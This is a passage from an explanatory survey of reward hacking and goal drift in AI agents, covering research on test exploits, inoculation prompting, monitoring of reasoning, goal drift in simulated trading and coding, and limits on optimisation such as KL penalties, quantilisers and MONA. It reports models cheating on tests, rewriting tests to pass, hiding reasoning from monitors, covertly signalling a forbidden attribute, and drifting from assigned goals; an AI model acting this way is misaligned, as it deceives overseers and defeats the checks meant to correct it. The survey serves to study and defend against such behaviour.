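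The amount of training and the weakness of the evaluations seem to me the most likely explanations, but nobody has run the experiment that would settle the question. It would involve training copies of one starting model with and without hints, under permission and under prohibition, and testing each copy at several stages.

Other evidence fits the narrower picture. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* used 8,993 artificial tasks in which the exploit did either minor or serious harm. Fine-tuning on the minor exploits led to a large increase in successful hacking on the serious ones, which is more harmful but is still cheating for a score. The prompts stated how the reward would be calculated, so the result is less informative about situations where a model has to guess. The wider kind of spread isn't peculiar to Anthropic's experiment, however. Thaman cites work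 by Betley and colleagues in which narrow training on insecure code led to misbehaviour on unrelated prompts.

### Repairing the tests

The most direct remedy is to remove opportunities for exploits. Thaman protected the scoring files, restricted what agents could read, varied the intermediate results and required proof of each step. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the task completion rate hardly changed (83.2% to 82.8%). No single measure achieved more than about half of this reduction in exploits.

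Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting agents read but not change the tests restored their performance, and helped most with models that cheat mainly by changing tests.

The simplest remedy was to let agents report that a task was faulty and stop. On the contradictory software tasks, this lowered the cheating rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Much of the OpenAI models' cheating apparently happened because the set-up kept prompting them to retry an impossible task.

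These experiments repaired tests for agents that had already finished training. An agent still in training keeps trying new strategies, and training reinforces those that exploit any remaining flaw. Rogero reports that when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain commands its agents used to find answers, the agents tried other commands. Thaman expects repairs to yield diminishing returns unless evaluations improve along with the models.

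Monitoring can catch some of what the repairs miss. Language models that reviewed agents' work detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on Zhong's puzzles, but only 42% to 65% on the larger software tasks. An agent's written reasoning often helps. Among Thaman's models that show their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, usually that the exploit was a sensible way to save effort. But developers can't safely make a monitor that reads this reasoning part of the reward because, as Rogero notes, training may then teach the model to hide its reasoning and keep cheating.

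### Widening the safety training

After training on human feedback, MacDiarmid's model behaved well in conversation but not in programming tasks. The obvious response is to extend safety training to programming and other work with tools. More varied training was also the last section's remedy for goal misgeneralisation, and it should help here for the same reason.

It also has the same gap. Safety training uses graders too, so a reward-seeking model could score well throughout and keep its goal. This matters because the model in the August experiment appeared aligned in evaluations where misconduct brought no reward. Training would have to include the expensive cases, in which an ordinary grader would miss the cheating but someone catches it and scores it correctly.

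### Giving permission during training

*Inoculation prompting* leaves the flawed reward in place and tries to limit what the model learns from exploiting it. During training, developers tell the model that exploiting the flaw is allowed, or even ask it to do so. They leave these instructions out when people use the model. They hope the model will have learned to cheat only when asked.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on flawed examples. Where the examples contained code that worked only on the supplied tests, they changed the training prompts to ask for such code. Across four settings, the models learned less of the bad behaviour and lost little of the useful skill. Another 2025 paper with the same main title found that adding a single instruction reduced unwanted side effects of fine-tuning.

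Part of the explanation may be that fine-tuning on an example changes a model less when the model was already likely to produce it. Suppose a model chooses between cheating and honest work, and cheats with probability p. Fine-tuning on an example of cheating then pushes the model towards cheating with a strength proportional to 1 − p. That factor is 0.95 when p is 0.05, but only 0.1 when the prompt asks for cheating and p is already 0.9. This fits another finding by Wichers and colleagues, that the prompts that elicit the bad behaviour most strongly before training also protect best against it.

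The meaning of the request also seems to matter in reinforcement learning. The theory, according to The Decoder, is that a model with permission to cheat no longer associates cheating with deception and sabotage. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a 75% to 90% reduction in the misalignment that followed from reward hacking in production training. The Decoder reports that Anthropic already uses the method in training Claude, as a backstop against exploits that the company fails to notice.

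This appears to conflict with Zhong's results, where strict instructions reduced cheating. The difference is whether the model is still learning. A model that has finished training may comply when told to "stop if a test is faulty", but a model that is rewarded during training for breaking a prohibition it was given becomes more likely to break the next one.

Giving a model permission to cheat doesn't stop it from cheating, so it may learn less of the task it was meant to learn. According to *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), the bad behaviour can still appear under unrelated prompts, and the method can make the desired behaviour harder to learn. A model that has learned to cheat on request may also cheat for anyone who makes the same or a similar request. Rogero adds that researchers don't understand well why the method works, and that Anthropic's own researchers recommend it only as one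 layer of defence.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* proposes a fix that uses a small set of clean examples, in which the model does the task without the bad behaviour. The model trains on these examples in several contexts so that it learns to behave well outside the context of the request. The bad behaviour became much rarer, and the models kept more of the desired behaviour than with ordinary inoculation. Developers need at least a few examples they know are clean, which may be hard to identify when the exploits are subtle.

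*Inoculation Adapters* replaces the prompt requesting bad behaviour with a small set of extra weights that already produce it. Developers attach these weights during training, keep them fixed, and remove them afterwards. The basic version strongly suppressed the bad behaviour, but the model retained less of the desired behaviour than it did with a prompt.

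## Do agents lose their goal over long tasks?

Over a long task, an agent can end up doing something other than what it was asked, even with correct instructions and no flawed test to exploit. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists some typical ways this happens. The agent may lose track of an earlier decision, declare a half-finished job done, or quietly drift from its goal.

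Scattered errors over a long task can look like the result of a consistently wrong goal, and the two need different remedies. Scattered errors often disappear on a second attempt, whereas a consistently wrong goal produces the same harm each time.

### Same failure rate, different errors

Suppose robots A and B each take 40% of their parcels to the wrong door. Robot A always fails at the same four addresses out of ten, and at each of those it always picks the same wrong door. Robot B picks the right door 60% of the time at every address, and each of four wrong doors 10% of the time.

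We can compare the robots by writing each delivery as a list with a 1 for the chosen door and a 0 for every other door. The error is the sum of the squared differences from the correct list, which is 0 for a right delivery and 2 for a wrong one. Both robots therefore have an average error of 0.8. We then average a robot's lists over many attempts at the same address. The squared distance from this average to the correct list is the *bias* term, and the spread of the attempts around the average is the *variance*. The two add up to the average error.

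Robot B's average list has 0.6 for the right door and 0.1 for each of the four wrong ones. Its bias term is 0.4² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.2, which leaves 0.6 for the variance.

| | Error | Bias term | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A: same wrong doors every time | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0% |
| Robot B: scattered wrong doors | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 75% |
| Robot C: right 90% of the time, otherwise always one particular wrong door | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

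The last column is easy to misread for Robot C. All the robot's stray parcels go to the same house, as if it were stealing for its owner, but nearly all its error counts as variance because it errs in only some of its attempts.

### What the "hot mess" study measured

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied this split to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models. They call the share of error due to variance *error-incoherence*. They usually ran each model on each task at least 30 times. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, questions about the model's own attitudes to safety, and software repairs scored by unit tests.

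Errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. Harder questions need more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each science question and each software repair into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was more incoherent, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

Model size had a less consistent effect. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an optimiser moving step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models reduced bias much faster than variance, which suggested that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue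 it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like AIs coherently pursuing goals nobody trained them to pursue. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear plant but gets distracted reading French poetry.

The study did not investigate why incoherence rises, so its results don't show whether the models forgot their instructions, built on early mistakes or guessed. The method also needs a well-defined correct answer, which open-ended goals and hidden aims lack.

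The researchers believe the reward in their tasks was not meaningfully misspecified. They worry that when the objective is wrong, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve. The study is therefore not evidence against the dangers of a flawed objective. In the software repair tasks, an agent that cheated to pass the unit tests would have counted as making no error.

### Criticism and replies

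In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM argued that the paper's measure of incoherence has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning. By this definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost entirely incoherent, yet RobertM saw no reason to be confident that it wouldn't coherently pursue harmful goals. RobertM also objected that incoherence stayed the same or fell as model size increased in most of the experiments.

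One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. Another defended the findings, arguing that AI companies work hard to reduce total error but do little to control how that error splits between bias and variance, so it is worth measuring which kind remains. A deceptive system would show up as bias, because it would consistently achieve an outcome that nobody wanted.

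That last point holds for a system like robot A. But a system that pursued its hidden aim in a random tenth of its attempts would look like robot C, and its errors would count as mostly incoherent.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the effect of length. On many questions, a short argument can make only one or two of the answers seem plausible, while a longer one can do so for several. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of which model was answering. Comparing short and long attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out. The link between length and incoherence is well supported, but it's unclear what it shows about the models.

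Inconsistent failures are still some evidence against a system having a wrong goal, because a capable system with such a goal would usually have no reason to act at random. One commenter who made this argument called the study "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming. That seems about right, because the tested tasks are far from the situations people worry about.

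### Goal drift in a trading simulation

*Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to deviate from its original goal over time. It is different from variance between runs, because an agent that drifts towards the same wrong goal in every run makes consistent errors, which count as bias. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift in a simulated investment firm, where the agent had to either maximise profits or minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The two goals required different stocks.

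The agent then received news and emails that favoured the other goal. An agent told to cut emissions might read about more profitable competitors, or hear from a pension fund that needed better returns. None of these messages contained a direct instruction to change its goal. If the agent put 80% of its budget into suitable stocks without this pressure and 60% with it, its drift score was 0.2. A score of 1 meant complete drift.

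With a prompt that simply stated the profit goal, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9. With the emissions goal, all four models scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling the models to pursue only the stated goal and ignore the other greatly reduced the drift.

An agent could score high under the simple prompt without having lost its goal. The most effective messages appealed to the models' training to be helpful, harmless and honest, and a fund manager might reasonably give some weight to its investors' concerns. That justification didn't apply under the stricter prompt.

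In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profits temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. This resembles the game with keys and chests, where an agent kept collecting keys it no longer needed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to buying the right stocks in all 240 runs, even after 64 steps of pursuing profits, and only occasionally kept some of the old ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 steps. The agents were generally worse at selling unsuitable stocks they already held than at avoiding new ones.

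To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction could not explain it alone. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies, suggesting that agents copy the pattern of their own past behaviour. The researchers consider this second result tentative because most of the correlations behind it weren't statistically significant.

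### Newer models and inherited drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with models from 2025. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B showed practically no drift over 30 steps when they had an explicit prompt and faced pressure alone.

The result changed when these models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but failed to pursue it fully. Only the two GPT-5 models consistently recovered, and only GPT-5.1 did so in the longest version of the test with a temporary goal.

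Many of the other models in that longest test invested new money correctly but kept the old, unsuitable stocks. They could state the goal, so they had not forgotten it.

The handover was much less harmful in a second simulation, where agents had to put insured patients first in an emergency-room queue. Most models recovered, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing investments. In the trading simulation, all the pressure tests with a handover used the same GPT-4o mini history, so they show that models can inherit drift but not how often they would in practice.

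Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a rule to follow over 12 programming requests, while comments in the code argued against it. When the rule favoured speed over security checks, GPT-5 mini broke it more often as the requests went on, and in every run by the ninth request. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke that rule. There was little drift when the rule favoured security and the comments argued for speed.

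### How errors build up and how checks stop them

Suppose an agent has an independent 1% chance at each step of making a ruinous mistake it can't undo. The chance of completing n steps without one is 0.99ⁿ, which is 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 and less than 1% for 500.

If the agent checks its work after every step and repairs nine mistakes in ten, the chance of a lasting mistake falls from 1% to 0.1% per step. It then completes 100 steps 90% of the time. But a check after the action can't undo a payment already sent or restore a file deleted without a copy. If 20 of the 100 steps can't be undone, the success rate is 75%. Checking those 20 steps before the agent acts, with the same accuracy, brings it back to 90%.

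This result depends heavily on the assumption that mistakes are independent. If one run in ten has a 10% chance of a mistake at each step and the other nine never go wrong, the average error rate is still 1% per step, but 90% of runs succeed without any checks. Agents that copy their own earlier mistakes would produce this kind of clustering, and a run that had gone wrong would then be unlikely to recover on its own.

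Repeating a task can also help. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question. Variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. In the delivery example, a robot could choose a door 25 times and take a vote before handing over the parcel. Robot B or robot C would almost always choose the right door this way, but robot A's attempts would agree on the wrong one. The incoherence measure is most useful in practice for indicating how much of the error repetition could remove.

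A checker that shares the agent's blind spot will miss the same mistake every time, and a checker can also be too strict. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes checkers that reject work that already meets the goal. It treats this as goal drift in a team of agents, because the checkers put their own role above the overall task.

### Drift or a stable unintended goal?

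An agent that behaves well for fifty steps and badly at the fifty-first may have drifted from its original goal, or it may have had an unintended goal all along and only then found an opportunity to pursue it. The timing alone doesn't show which happened, but developers could run several other tests.

One test is to give a fresh copy of the agent the same situation without the history. If the bad behaviour disappears, something in the history was causing it, as in the handovers from GPT-4o mini. If it persists, a stable goal becomes a more likely explanation.

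Another test is to swap the assigned goal and the competing one. If pressure alone causes drift, an agent should drift in both directions, as all four models did in the original trading test. GPT-5 mini drifted towards security but hardly at all away from it, which suggests a lasting preference for security. Its violations also increased over the run, so a stable preference and a growing effect of context can both contribute to drift.

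*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes a third test, which is to restate the goal just before the critical decision. This is meant to find cases where the agent has lost track of earlier information. For cases where it never had the information, the post suggests prompting it to investigate before it acts. Failures that persist after both steps would point to a problem with the agent's values. The post predicts few such failures but reports no experiment.

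A reminder could also mislead the developers, because a reward-seeking agent might take it as a sign that somebody is about to grade the decision. The developers would need to include the reminder in some runs where the agent had good reason to believe nobody would check.

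## Does limiting optimisation protect against a wrong objective?

Developers who can't find the flaw in an objective can still limit how hard a system optimises it. In the example with three possible answers, stopping at the right level of optimisation pressure would have avoided the fall in true value, even if nobody knew what was wrong with the score. Knowing where to stop is hard, and the methods below need quite different information to choose that point.

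### The KL penalty

The standard limit for language models is a penalty on KL divergence from the reference policy. As Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) set out in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, training then maximises

expected specified reward − β × KL divergence

The reward model learned from people's judgements of answers like the reference policy's, so its scores should be most reliable close to that policy.

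But KL divergence is an average over everything the model does, so it rises very little when a very rare output becomes a little less rare. Raising an output's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred gives a KL divergence of only 0.08, compared with 0.37 for the delivery robot's shift towards leaving parcels on the step.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers reward errors with a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. It proves that some policies can then earn arbitrarily high specified reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy, yet have no more intended value than that policy.

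The construction is simple. Suppose that errors are unrelated to true value and that an error above x has a chance of 1 in x², as in the earlier example about tails. Choose some threshold t, and raise the share of outputs with errors above t to 5/t:

| Threshold t | Original share above t | New share | Rise in mean score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 | about 10 | 0.26 |
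| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 200 | about 10 | 0.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 200,000 | about 10 | 0.00007 |

The last policy gives one vastly overrated answer in 200,000 and otherwise behaves as before. Its mean score is 10 points higher, but its true value is almost unchanged. Replacing the 5 with a larger number can make the gain arbitrarily large.

"Catastrophic" is a strong word for this failure, because the policy fails to improve rather than doing damage. A policy this close to the reference policy can cause great harm only if some of the reference policy's very rare outputs are enormously harmful.

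The theorem also shows only that such policies exist. With a fixed β, Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, which may allow real improvement. They worry more about adjusting β to keep the divergence at a target. A model can then raise its reward by making its rare hacks more extreme without increasing the divergence, and they expect the intended value to end up near where it started.

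The penalty works well if the error has a light tail and is independent of true value. Kwa's group proves that true value then grows without limit as β shrinks, provided it has no upper limit of its own. Both conditions matter, and a light tail is not enough without independence. Suppose true value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the score is exact except for middling answers, with true values between −1 and 1, which receive a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value, but extreme scores come almost entirely from middling answers with large positive errors. However hard one selects, the expected true value can't end up above 1.

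To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 answers generated by a language model roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for strings of text that the larger model scored too highly. A policy that used the best of these strings 1% of the time would have gained 0.026 points of reward, very little for a KL divergence of 13.35. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so it can't exclude a heavy tail.

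Light-tailed errors alone don't explain the downturn Gao's group measured, and Kwa and colleagues think the errors there depended on true value. They conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself explain the success of training on human feedback.

Capping the reward would rule out heavy tails, as a checker that awards only 0 or 1 already does. But for a trading system whose profits really are heavy-tailed, a cap removes the incentive to seek enormous gains and avoid enormous losses. A bounded score can also still mislead, as the three-answer example shows.

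### A penalty that grows faster with rarity

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from how designers usually choose a proxy, which is to picture ordinary behaviour and pick a measure that correlates with success under it. Average speed is a fair measure of traffic flow while people drive normally, but not when self-driving cars learn to block the slip roads. This keeps the motorway fast but leaves the cars stuck behind them waiting.

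They therefore call a reward function an *r-correlated proxy* if it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. This definition is much less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues, which rules out nearly every proxy. It also allows the proxy's error to be very large for states and actions that the reference policy seldom visits, unlike the guarantee that required the error to be small everywhere.

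Their remedy uses *chi-squared divergence*. It is calculated by squaring each option's new probability, dividing by its old probability, adding up the results and subtracting 1. In the three-answer example, switching entirely to the common answer 1 gives 1.04, while switching to the rare answer 3 gives 49. The KL divergences are 0.71 and 3.91, a much smaller difference.

A lower limit on the true reward follows in a few steps. Put both rewards on a scale where they average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus a remainder, which has a variance of 1 − r² and no correlation with the true reward. By a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz), moving to a new policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. Any further rise in the proxy must come from the true reward,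 so

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

Developers can estimate the right-hand side if they know r. If it is above zero, the true reward has improved. Maximising it amounts to maximising the proxy minus a penalty, and r determines how strong the penalty should be.

In the three-answer example, where r is 0.88, the best policy by this measure gives answer 1 about 95% of the time and answer 3 about 5%, for a mean true value of 0.87. The best KL penalty did about as well, at 0.86, but finding it required knowing the true value at many levels of pressure. The chi-squared penalty requires only the correlation under the starting behaviour and the spread of the proxy's scores.

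The other advantage of the chi-squared divergence appears in the heavy-tailed example. It is about 25 in every row of that table, so a policy can't escape the penalty by making its hacks rarer and more extreme. But if the chance of an error above x were 1 in x^1.5, such hacks would shrink the chi-squared divergence towards zero as well.

Laidlaw and colleagues also change what the penalty compares. Training on human feedback usually compares the probabilities of actions, but small changes in action can add up to a very different situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each decision stayed close to the reference policy's actions, but patients' glucose went far outside the healthy range. Their method instead compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action. The two comparisons are the same for a chatbot that answers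 a single question, but they can differ a lot for an agent that works through many steps.

These were the median true rewards over five runs:

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
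| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run |

Either penalty prevented the collapse. The chi-squared penalty also achieved about 85% of the possible improvement over the reference policy in the traffic and glucose simulations, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation, where the proxy left out the political downsides of decisions. For the chatbot, results with the two penalties differed by less than the spread between runs with the KL penalty.

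The figures somewhat overstate the performance of both methods, because each uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A developer who could measure true reward well enough to tune the penalty this way would have less need for a proxy. The theory provides a setting for the chi-squared penalty that avoids this tuning, but only if r is known, and estimating r requires a sample of the reference policy's behaviour with trustworthy scores. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition.

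### Stopping at the right boundary

Karwowski and colleagues limit optimisation by ending it early. They derive the stopping point by treating policies as points and reward functions as directions, as in the earlier argument about hackable rewards. In a finite world, the points for all policies fill a *polytope*, a solid with flat sides and a deterministic policy at each corner. Training on the proxy moves the point in the proxy's direction until it meets a side. The point then slides along that side in the direction that raises the proxy most.

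A walker on a flat field shows how optimising a proxy can go wrong. Suppose the proxy reward increases fastest due north and the true reward increases fastest 30 degrees east of north. In the open field, each kilometre the walker travels north brings 0.87 km of progress in the true direction. The walker then reaches a fence that runs 20 degrees north of west. Each kilometre along it still gains 0.34 km northward but loses 0.17 km in the true direction. The true reward therefore starts to fall at the fence while the proxy keeps rising, which is the downturn in Goodhart's law.

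A fence running north-west would have been harmless. Each kilometre along it gains 0.71 km northwards and 0.26 km in the true direction. What matters is how much the proxy still rises for each unit of distance. If the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, the true reward can't fall as long as that rate stays above

sin θ × length of the proxy's reward vector

With an angle of 30 degrees and a proxy vector of length 1, the limit is 0.5, so the walker should stop at the first fence and follow the second. Each new side deflects the steepest path further, so the rate only declines as optimisation continues along it, and once the rate falls below the limit, it stays there.

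The rule is pessimistic because developers know at most the size of the angle, not its direction. If the true reward pointed 30 degrees *west* of north, following the first fence would have gained 0.77 km per kilometre, and stopping would forgo that gain. Of all the points on the path, the stopping point has the highest worst-case reward across the reward functions within the angle.

In Karwowski's simulated worlds, the rule prevented every downturn, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Only about a fifth of these experiments had a downturn to prevent, so this is a large loss for protection that was usually not needed. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a downturn is essential.

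The rule also fails if the assumed angle is too small, and the result can then be as bad as with no limit. Developers could estimate the angle by having experts judge some of the behaviour. To make the rule less wasteful, Karwowski's group suggests collecting more information about the true reward when the rate reaches the limit, and then continuing to optimise.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies when to stop drawing samples in best-of-n sampling. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, stopping at a suitable threshold, which the paper calls *hedging*, reached the peak of the true reward without the later decline. A softer version of best-of-n, which favours high-scoring answers without always choosing the highest, also reached the peak. If the proxy is at odds with the true reward from the start, the best choice is not to optimise at all. As in the experiments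 by Gao's group, though, the "true" reward was another reward model.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a limit on optimisation that doesn't depend on how the specified reward is wrong. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. A *q-quantiliser* starts with a reference distribution over actions, such as a model of how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by their specified reward, keeps the top-ranked actions whose probabilities add up to q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its original probability. With q = 0.01, it chooses from the top 1% of the distribution.

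The guarantee takes two lines to derive. The quantiliser discards some actions and scales up the rest to make their probabilities add up to 1 again. An action with reference probability p therefore has a new probability of at most p/q. If h is the harm an action does, which is never negative, then

expected harm = Σ (new probability × h) ≤ Σ (p/q × h) = (expected harm of the reference) / q

If expected harm under the reference distribution is 0.001 and q = 0.01, the quantiliser's expected harm is at most 0.1. This bound holds however badly the specified reward ranks harmful actions, because it is calculated for the worst case, in which every harmful action is in the top 1%. According to MIRI, no strategy with the same guarantee on harm scores higher on the specified reward.

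Best-of-n sampling has a similar bound. The chance that a particular answer appears in n draws is at most n times its probability in a single draw, so best-of-100 can multiply expected harm by at most 100. A KL penalty does not set such a limit. The first policy in the heavy-tailed table made some outputs 500 times more frequent with a KL divergence of only 0.26.

On the three-answer example, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 gives answer 1 with probability 0.96 and answer 3 with probability 0.04, so the mean true value is 0.88. With q = 0.02, it always gives answer 3, and the true value falls to 0.40. Choosing q therefore has the same difficulty as choosing β, although the worst case is known in advance.

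That assurance depends on the quality of the reference. If the reference's expected harm is 0.02 instead of 0.001, the bound at q = 0.01 is 2, which is useless when the worst possible harm is 1. A reference without any good unusual actions is also a problem, because the quantiliser can only choose actions the reference might take. The forum post *when to use quantilization* describes the underlying assumption that people who write a reward function may forget some failures but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. Harm missing from the reward function must therefore be rare in the reference. This seems reasonable for catastrophes that people almost never cause, but less so for carelessness common to everyone.

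The bound weakens when a quantiliser makes repeated decisions. Suppose a disaster takes three particular actions in a row, each with a probability of 1% under the reference, so it happens once in a million runs. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 at every step could take each action 10% of the time and cause the disaster once in a thousand runs. Quantilising once over whole plans would restore the limit of ten times the reference's risk, but would apply much less optimisation to each step.

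A system that aims only for "good enough" results might still build an unrestricted maximiser, since that is an effective way to get them. A quantiliser has some protection against this, because it will rarely delegate to such a machine if the reference almost never does.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* tests a version of this idea in a gridworld. The grid had up to four real goals, each with a reward of 0.9, and one faulty square that displayed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. An ordinary learner went for the faulty square and earned little true reward. An agent that chose at random among states above a reward threshold observed similar rewards but earned much more true reward, though the amount varied much more between runs. The best threshold depended on how many real goals there were, which the agent's designer might not know.

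### Pessimism and groups of reward models

All the limits so far discourage unusual behaviour, even when the reward model scores it correctly. *Pessimism* instead lowers the score where the reward model is uncertain. This addresses the weakness that Aouad's group pointed out, that reward models give confident scores to answers unlike any in their data.

Developers can estimate uncertainty by training several reward models, for example from different random starting points, and measuring how much they disagree. Suppose three models score a familiar answer 0.60, 0.62 and 0.64, and a strange one 0.35, 0.60 and 1.00. Ranking the answers by average score puts the strange one first, 0.65 to 0.62, while ranking them by lowest score puts the familiar one first, 0.60 to 0.35.

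Combining several reward models protects only against errors that the models make separately. If everyone who compared answers was biased towards confident prose, every model trained on those comparisons will overrate it, and the models will agree with one another. Suppose each model's error has a variance of 1, half of it from mistakes they all share. Averaging ten models reduces the variance to 0.55, and averaging a thousand leaves it just above 0.5. A penalty on disagreement doesn't reduce the shared errors either, and optimisation will mostly exploit those once the penalty prevents it from exploiting the others.

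Replacing human judges with AI ones may not provide the missing independence. Wang and colleagues note that a reward signal from an AI judge inherits that model's blind spots, and that systems and their evaluators often come to share blind spots when they adapt to each other during training. A group of reward models therefore benefits more from different sources of information than from extra members. For the delivery company, a customer's complaint adds more information than a second copy of the faulty counter.

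*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to best-of-n sampling. It subtracts a penalty for uncertain answers from the reward instead of forcing the chosen answers to resemble the model's usual ones. The researchers trained the uncertainty estimator only on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They then compared selection with and without the penalty on those problems, on harder maths and on a broad set of reasoning tasks. The broad set is the most demanding test, because an uncertainty estimate can be as unreliable on unfamiliar material as the reward model it is supposed to correct.

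### Limiting how far ahead training rewards reach

Some hacks need several steps, such as weakening a test now to pass it later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the incentive for these. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, credits it only with its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful it looks for the future. In the notation of the first section, the discount factor is 0, and

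score of an action = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The agent can still learn to make long plans, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer when the agent takes it. The agent gains nothing from setting up a later hack unless the overseer approves of the setup. Short-sighted agents also had less severe downturns in Karwowski's experiments, though these used no approval signal.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivially easy tests, so poor code passed. MONA used the same reward function at each step and led to a lower measured reward, but the resulting code did better on hidden tests.

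In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text. The data were biased so that nationality perfectly predicted the rewarded decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

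The third setting was a small grid where an agent earned a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the run when it detected this. The agent could get the reward twice by first pushing one box in front of the camera. Agents with a long enough horizon learned this hack, while the fully short-sighted agent pushed in one box as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task. Even with a lot of noise, there was still a horizon long enough for the task but too short for the hack.

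The approval must not depend on what happens afterwards. In the loan setting, Farquhar's group tried basing approval on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model that read the rewritten application. The agent learned to covertly pass nationality to the copy, and the hack returned.

The language-model tests were artificial in some ways. Each run had only two steps, and the programming model was prompted to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. The tests show that the mechanism works, but not how much skill would be lost on a long software project.

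MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. The programming agent could still write code that recognises the expected tests and returns their answers. Many exploits by current coding agents, such as copying an answer file, may also take only one step. How much MONA helps therefore depends on what counts as a step, and Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. An agent can also earn the overseer's approval by making a bad action look useful. A model trained with MONA may still pursue long-term aims it acquired elsewhere in training.

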